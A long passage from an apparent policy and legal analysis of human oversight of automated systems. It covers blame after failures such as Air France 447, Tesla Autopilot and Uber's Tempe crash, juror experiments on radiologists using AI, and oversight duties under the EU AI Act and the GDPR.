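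In her other main case, Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic in 2009 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning started again whenever the pilots correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor on other aircraft.

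Elish does not think operators are blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents, because of a software error that appeared when technicians typed commands quickly. The machine's display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Press reports blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned.

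The idea is hard to test because blaming the operator is sometimes fair. Elish writes that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to recover from the stall. To show that people blamed someone too much, a researcher needs a separate measure of how much control that person had. Sterz and colleagues propose conditions for effective oversight, such as the power to intervene and knowledge of the situation, that could serve as this measure. Elish studied press coverage and public perceptions, and says she did not examine legal liability. Courts take longer than newspapers and hear from both sides, so they might divide the blame differently.

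### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention throughout. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* case brief states that Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

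McGee, the driver, settled with the victims before the trial. Tesla argued that he had caused the crash by being distracted, and that his foot on the accelerator had overridden the system's control of speed. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury held Tesla partly responsible because its design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive.

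Compensation totaled about $129 million. Florida law generally divides compensation by share of fault, so Tesla owed about $43 million of it. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Under the EU rule on third parties, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the full compensation if the car was defective, and would then have to pursue the driver for his share. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

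The verdict does not fit the idea of a moral crumple zone very well. The driver took most of the blame, but he also had a good deal of control, since he could have watched the road or stopped the car. The jury also held the company responsible for encouraging his inattention, although jurors with an instinct to protect the technology could easily have blamed him alone.

But one verdict is weak evidence of what juries usually do. In 2023, two California juries found for Tesla in trials over crashes that plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. Many other cases never produce a verdict. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes the case of a driver who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a parked fire truck in California. The judge had let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers, but the parties settled on confidential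 terms.

The verdict in *Benavides* may not stand either. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber and other business groups argued that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. This is the argument from custom again, and a hospital could use it too if no other hospital paid for second readings.

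Much of the dispute concerns punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the whole judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

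A smaller share of the fault doesn't by itself rule out punitive damages, because a company that is one-third responsible for a crash could still have acted in a way that deserves punishment. But if the court removed the punitive damages and left the rest, Tesla would pay less than a fifth of the original sum, even though its share of the fault would still be 33%.

The case also shows why access to evidence matters. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Under the EU directive, a court would presume a product defective if its manufacturer failed to disclose such data after being ordered to.

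### How mock jurors judge radiologists

In two experiments, members of the public decided whether a radiologist had met the duty of care in a case very close to the hospital's. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered brain damage and sued.

Bernstein and colleagues published the first experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and Xi and Shroff (2025) summarise its design in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Bernstein's team randomly assigned 1,334 American adults to the brain-bleed case or to one about a missed lung cancer, and then to one of five versions of that case. In some versions, participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

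| Version of the brain-bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

Participants were much harsher on a radiologist who had disagreed with a correct AI. The same was true in the lung cancer case, where 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer, compared with about 64% when there was no AI or the AI had also missed it.

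In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magical and always right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes errors. This explains the leniency towards radiologists who contradicted an AI with a known error rate, but less obviously explains the 34%, since those participants learned that the AI's all-clears are right 99% of the time. They may have thought that relying on such an AI was reasonable, or that a bleed it missed must have been very hard to see.

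The hospital could present a similar figure in court, because only 0.6% of its AI's all-clears are wrong. The patient's lawyer could respond with the catch rate. If the hospital's radiologists find 60% of the bleeds that the AI misses, a radiologist who missed one did worse than her colleagues usually do. An honest account would include both figures, but none of the participants saw anything like a catch rate.

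In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues kept the brain-bleed case and made the AI right every time. The abstract of a preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the results for 282 participants. About 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when she read it first without the AI and again with it. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

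The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the patient suffered the same harm, so her way of working changed how people judged her. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the share who blamed her after two readings was close to the share in the earlier study when no AI was used. In the version with two readings, she looked at the scan twice and also formed a view before she saw the AI's, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. If forming her own view first mattered, the hospital could get most of the legal benefit by having radiologists record their reading before they see the AI's, without paying for a full extra reading.

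AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the bleed. These misses are the hospital's main problem, but the follow-up instead covers patients whose bleeds the AI flags and radiologists wrongly dismiss. There would be 19 such patients a year if radiologists dismissed 2% of the AI's correct flags.

Participants in both experiments read a short description and answered one yes-or-no question, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony, see the scan and argue with each other before deciding. Many malpractice cases also settle out of court, although lawyers negotiate settlements partly by guessing what a jury would do. The differences between the versions are probably more reliable than the percentages.

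The experiments provide little evidence on whether the blame was misplaced. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag has both the scan and a warning about it, so harsher judgement may be fair. The other result is closer to Elish's concern. When the AI also failed, participants blamed the radiologist about as often as when she had worked alone, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. But participants could not assign any of the blame to the hospital or the provider. To test the moral crumple zone properly, researchers would have to let participants divide the blame, as the Florida jury did.

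### The pull towards agreeing with the AI

Evidence from Germany suggests that the pattern is not limited to American laypeople. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated and extended an American experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In their version, an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a patient with ovarian cancer, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

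| AI's advice and doctor's decision | American laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups rated the doctor least reasonable for rejecting the AI's advice to give the standard dose, a choice that went against both the AI and standard care. When the AI advised a nonstandard dose, the doctor could follow the AI or standard care but not both, and no group clearly preferred accepting or rejecting the advice.

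If the two effects simply add up, the averages give a rough estimate of each. Following the AI added about 0.4 points among Americans, and giving standard care added about 0.3. Among German physicians, the figures were 0.5 and 0.2. The physicians' result is striking because German courts draw their experts from the medical profession, and doctors might be expected to trust established practice more than software. However, the physicians came from only four university hospitals, and the effect of standard care in their group was not statistically significant.

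The effects were also modest. Every average was above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants tended to think that a careful doctor could have made even the decision they rated least reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded more than two fifths of participants under criteria set in advance, such as failing an attention check. They also asked about a choice of treatment, on which reasonable doctors can differ, whereas whether a scan shows a bleed has one correct answer.

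Together, the experiments suggest that a radiologist who wants to avoid liability should agree with the AI. If she dismisses a flag and is wrong, a jury may be harder on her than if she had used no AI. If she accepts an all-clear and is wrong, she is probably no worse off than without the AI, and may be better off if the jury hears how rarely the AI errs. This gives her a legal reason to defer too readily to the AI, the automation bias that human-factors specialists are trying to reduce. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird, an associate professor of radiology at Brown University, warns that patients face needless anxiety, tests and follow-up care when doctors are afraid to disagree with the AI. At the hospital, this could happen to up to 450 patients a year, because the AI flags their scans by mistake.

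Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes practices more time but probably reduces liability when the radiologist misses something. If the radiologist were required only to record her reading before seeing the AI's, she would still have evidence that she had looked for herself. But if she noted a possible bleed, saw the AI's all-clear and deleted the note, the patient's lawyer could use the record to show that she had been right the first time.

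## What the law accepts as effective oversight

Unlike a patient, who can sue only after an injury, a regulator can find a hospital's oversight inadequate before anyone is hurt. Under the AI Act, the regulator would rely mainly on Article 14, which covers how providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26, which covers what deployers must do when they use those systems. Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch.

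### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. A provider therefore can't rely on users, such as radiologists, to make up for software that fails those requirements.

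Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of software that analyzes head scans could program it to hide its result until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. If the provider only recommended this in the instructions, each hospital's managers would have to enforce it.

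The provider must also supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What the provider of the head-scan software could supply |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates, and examples of bleeds it tends to miss |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | A warning and a training module |
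| (c) Interpret its output correctly | An explanation that "no flag" does not mean "no bleed" |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that reopens a cleared scan |
| (e) Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A switch that sends all scans to the ordinary reading list |

A provider could argue that it has complied once overseers have these abilities, regardless of how they use them. The hospital's radiologists can override any all-clear, but they still miss 20 bleeds a year. An authority could reply that the article begins with the word "effectively" and is meant to reduce risk, so abilities that overseers rarely manage to use are not enough. The authority's reading seems closer to the article's purpose, but it doesn't settle whether 60% is enough. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements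 in AI Regulation?* that defining when oversight is truly effective remains a challenge.

The European Commission (2026) plans to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. These may help, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose two reviewers err independently. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But they will also reject more true matches, because if each confirms 90% of them, both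 will confirm only 81%. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exempt some of the uses with the most serious consequences.

This rule does not require the hospital to use a second radiologist. Having two people confirm every flag would reduce false alarms but would not catch the bleeds that the AI never flags.

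### What the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow a high-risk system's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". *Article 26* lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions require only that a radiologist review every result, the hospital can decide how many results she reviews in a shift, but it would have to argue that a radiologist with 100 scans to read still has the "necessary support".

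Deployers must also monitor the system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, if a deployer finds that using the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents.

It is not obvious how this applies to a hospital that has just measured a catch rate of 60%. The software contributes to 20 undetected bleeds a year, which could count as a risk to health, but if the radiologists would find 90% of all bleeds without it, suspending it would raise that number to 100. In this context, "risk" in EU product law generally means harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's purpose, so the hospital could probably keep using the software. It would still be wise to tell the provider about the result, since the provider may be relying on radiologists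 to catch far more.

Some of the deployer's duties concern human agency. Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. This covers job applicants but not the hospital's patients, because the head-scan software is high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The hospital must still keep any of the software's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Providers and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

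### Why awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier analyse the duty to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The duty falls on the provider, although much of what causes the bias happens in the deployer's workplace. They argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes, and question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it.

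Suppose the provider explains automation bias in its manual and displays a warning every morning. The hospital assigns qualified radiologists, but gives them too many scans and praises those who finish early. If the radiologists defer to the software despite the warnings, an authority would find it hard to say who broke which rule.

The authority would also find it hard to prove that the radiologists had deferred to the software. A radiologist who passes a quiz about automation bias may still accept an all-clear too readily on a night shift, so the authority would need the human-factors specialists' comparison of how many bleeds radiologists find with and without the software's result. Even a large difference would not prove that the provider had failed in its duty, because the provider only has to make it possible for radiologists to be aware of the bias. The trial with AI-trained physicians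 suggests that people who know about the bias can still have it.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. An authority could then check whether the provider had adopted a remedy supported by decent evidence, such as having radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI's. This would be much easier to establish than what a radiologist was aware of. But research on several other remedies, including explanations, is unsettled, so a standard that prescribed them too early could make oversight worse.

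### When the duties begin

When the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it postponed Articles 14 and 26 but did not change their wording.

| System | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as the head-scan software | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

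Machinery now follows a separate route. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The hospital may wait longer than the table suggests because systems already on the market are exempt. According to a recital, the date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model goes on the market. If the provider sells one copy of its software before August 2028, it can keep selling that version to other hospitals without meeting Article 14. An improved version with a significantly different design would have to comply, which gives providers a slight incentive not to redesign their software. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities still applies.

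Two other changes could weaken oversight in practice. The Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, apply to products whose own laws already give equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 and could include medical devices. The amendment also softened the general duty to train staff about AI. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training.

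Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mostly give the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also call the changes cosmetic with regard to Article 14, since the legislators could have explained what "effectively" means but did not.

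### Which standards exist

The legislators expected harmonised standards to supply much of the missing detail. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one that August. The delay was one of the official reasons for postponing the rules.

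So far only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, is in place. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Because the standard concerns how a provider organises its work, a provider could comply fully without showing that anybody can oversee its software.

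The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The quality management standard went out for comment in October 2025 and took about a year to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, the oversight standard would reach it around August 2027, four months before the rules for Annex III systems begin.

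DIN's published contents list is promising. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has headings for how quickly overseers must react, overload, and cases where people cannot intervene in real time. It also has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it, although both fit on a single page. For biometric identification, it includes ways to keep the reviewers independent, and the figure of one false match in a hundred depends on their independence.

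If the final standard requires providers to test for automation bias, authorities will have stronger evidence to inspect than a warning in a manual. But DIN says the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The presumption of conformity that comes with harmonised standards also covers only the requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, not a hospital's duties under Article 26. A hospital could therefore buy software that meets the standard and still overload the people who oversee it.

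The draft international standard ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on human oversight, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. On its *Information technology* (2025) page, DIN invited comments on the draft until February 2026.

Who writes these documents matters because they may end up defining effective oversight. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more open, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

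### When a human's part counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

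If a bank's loan officer really decides each application, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but the bank's software remains high-risk under the AI Act even if a human checks everything. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, providers cannot remove a system from the high-risk category just because it has human oversight. The GDPR therefore gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their staff contribute, and courts have had to examine whether such claims are true.

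The leading case is the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for details of its data and methods. SCHUFA explained its scoring in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

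The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from a company that did not know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would have owed her nothing under Article 22.

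The judgment therefore focuses on how much the score influences the decision. If the score determines the answer in practice, Article 22 still applies even when an employee formally approves each refusal. A high rate of agreement between the employee and the score is not enough to show this, since even a perfect radiologist would nearly always agree with the hospital's AI. A court would also have to find out whether the employee examines each case herself.

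Data protection authorities give more practical guidance. The Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's authorities until 2018, wrote in its guidelines on automated decisions that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the automated result without any real influence on it does not count as oversight. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office adds in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and consider other factors.

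An Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber in April 2023. The company had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on human involvement should therefore expect to have to prove it.

The hospital's radiologist would probably pass these tests, since she looks at the scan itself, is qualified to disagree and can change the result. The legal position is less secure if an emergency doctor, relying on the software's all-clear, sends a patient home before she has opened the scan. The emergency doctor has also examined the patient, so the decision may not be solely automated, but the radiologist played no part in it. A radiologist could also pass easily and still catch only 60% of the AI's misses, because Article 22 concerns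 her involvement in the decision rather than her accuracy.

### Rules in the United Kingdom, South Korea and California

Legislators elsewhere have recently written human involvement into law in different ways.

| Place | Current rule | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 from February 2026. It permits most significant automated decisions with safeguards, but restricts those based on sensitive data such as health records | A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement" |
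| South Korea | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including some medical uses | Operators must arrange human management and supervision and keep records of their safety measures |
| California | Privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 | The human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |

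South Korea's law is closest to the AI Act because it makes supervision a duty. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The British and Californian rules are closer to the GDPR because human involvement determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply.

California's definition is probably the easiest to check. An auditor could ask a loan officer to explain a score, see what else is on her screen and find out whether she may overrule the score. She could meet all three requirements and still miss most of the software's mistakes. None of the three jurisdictions requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors.

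### Checklists and tests of overseers

Who checks compliance in Europe depends on the product. For medical software that already needs independent approval, the assessor will check the Article 14 requirements in the same procedure. Providers of recruitment software will mostly assess their own compliance. In either case, whoever does the assessment has to decide what counts as evidence.

Langer and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, with an auditor working through a checklist at one extreme. Their sample items cover whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. These closely resemble the questions in the European expert group's 2020 list and share its weakness, although a small company can at least answer them cheaply. Adding items does not solve the problem, because an auditor could keep specifying skills, shift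 lengths and other working conditions indefinitely.

Researchers can test overseers by having them monitor an AI system for a set period and recording whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the AI accurately. They can also compare designs, for instance by giving overseers different kinds of explanation. These tests provide direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test, since a software update or a change of staff could make the old result obsolete.

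The hospital would need many planted bleeds to measure its radiologists' detection rate precisely. If it planted 50 and they caught 30, the measured rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 46% and 72%. With 200 planted and 120 caught, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%. An authority that required proof of a rate above 50% would have to reject the smaller test and accept the larger one, although the measured rate was 60% in both.

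Some harms are difficult to test for. The hospital can eventually establish whether a patient had a bleed, but people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair, and a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies its choices afterwards.

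They suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist's results aren't clear enough. This is sensible, but a checklist can give clear but misleading results. It would be safer to decide whether to test based on how much harm an unnoticed error could do. A hospital would then have to test its radiologists even if its paperwork looked good.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent checklist. Developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, it turns Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act and the Act's documentation requirements into 94 items and 488 guiding questions. It is for providers whose software uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The provider must show that it satisfies every item, and the questions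 help it collect the evidence.

One question on Article 14 concerns the information and tools that help overseers interpret the output, such as a display of which features mattered most to an applicant's score. The provider could submit examples of these explanations as evidence. Submitting examples is more demanding than answering yes or no, because somebody has to produce the explanations and an assessor can look at them. But the examples would not show that recruiters notice more mistakes when they see the explanations, and the radiology experiments suggest that some explanations lead people to notice fewer.

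Punzi and colleagues also point out that the company that makes the language model may keep its training data and methods secret, while the recruitment provider remains legally responsible for the finished system. If the provider does not know why the model gave an applicant a low score, it can hardly explain this to the recruiter who is supposed to oversee it. More questions cannot fix this problem. A written agreement can oblige the model's maker to share information, but a small provider may have little power to negotiate one. The paper leaves an empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work, so nobody yet knows whether companies that use it oversee their systems better.

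### What the hospital could document and leave unproven

Organisations often have weaker evidence than this. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that need to document human oversight typically point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The hospital could have much better evidence than a chart and still not show that its radiologists catch the AI's errors.

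| Duty | What the hospital could put on file | What would remain unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers understand the system's limits (Article 14) | The provider's error rates and training certificates | Whether they recognise the kinds of bleed it misses |
| They remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Signed statements that they have read the warning | Whether an all-clear still influences them |
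| They can override the output (Article 14) | A log of the 30 bleeds they corrected last year | How many they failed to correct |
| They can stop the system safely (Article 14) | A record of a successful shutdown | Whether they read scans as well without it |
| They have competence, authority and support (Article 26) | Qualifications, job descriptions and rotas | Whether they have enough time and feel free to disagree |
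| The hospital monitors the system (Article 26) | Minutes of monthly meetings and incident reports | Whether anyone looks for errors that nobody has reported |

Documents can expose bad oversight fairly well, even though they are poor evidence of good oversight. A missing certificate may show that a night-shift radiologist never had the training, and a rota may show that she reads twice as many scans as her colleagues. An authority can check such records quickly in every hospital in a country, which it could not do with trials.

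The hospital's test supplies the evidence missing from the third row, but lawyers cannot determine from it whether the hospital complies, because no provision sets a minimum rate. The result does make some of the other documents harder to defend. Managers who know the rate and leave the workload unchanged will struggle to argue that their radiologists have the "necessary support", and a provider that learns of the rate may have to revise its instructions.

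Without the test, an inspector would have little chance of finding the problem in the hospital's logs, because a scan with a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist missed looks the same as any other scan on which they agreed.

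## Where the four assessments conflict

Accident investigators, police, prosecutors, safety engineers and human-factors researchers have all examined the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.)

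### The Tempe crash

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and discarded her previous positions each time the label changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane.

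| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the label, with no plan to brake for her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
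| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently for nonexistent hazards. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only reduce the impact, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It gave no alarm at the start of the delay, when a warning would have been more useful.

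Video from inside the car showed that Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

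Uber had also disabled two safeguards, the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

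The other safeguard was a second operator. Uber had stopped using one about five months before the crash, after the tablet made it easier to take notes on the system's behaviour. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators. Uber's cameras filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The testing unit had no safety division or formal safety plan.

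The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It found that Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

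In a March 2019 letter, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons (Polk 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

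### What each profession saw and missed

A safety engineer would notice the missing layers of protection. Vasquez was looking down for about 34% of that trip. Suppose a hazard had arisen at a random moment, that she would have missed it if she was looking down, and that Volvo's braking would independently have failed to prevent 3 collisions in 20. Both would then have failed about 5% of the time (0.34 × 0.15). Switching off the braking raised that to 34%. This is a rough illustration, because it relies on one trip and on a simulation with ideal sensors, and she might have looked up in time. It also can't show whether she deserved punishment.

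Human-factors specialists would ask why the driver stopped watching. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and people monitor reliable automation badly. In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) used the crash to compare ways of investigating collisions. They recommended drawing an Actor Map of the people and organisations that could have created the conditions for the crash, and an AcciMap of what each of them did. Stanton and Salmon explain in *Actor Map and AcciMap* that this moves attention from the driver and pedestrian to the wider system. But showing that a dozen parties contributed does not establish how a court should divide the damages among them.

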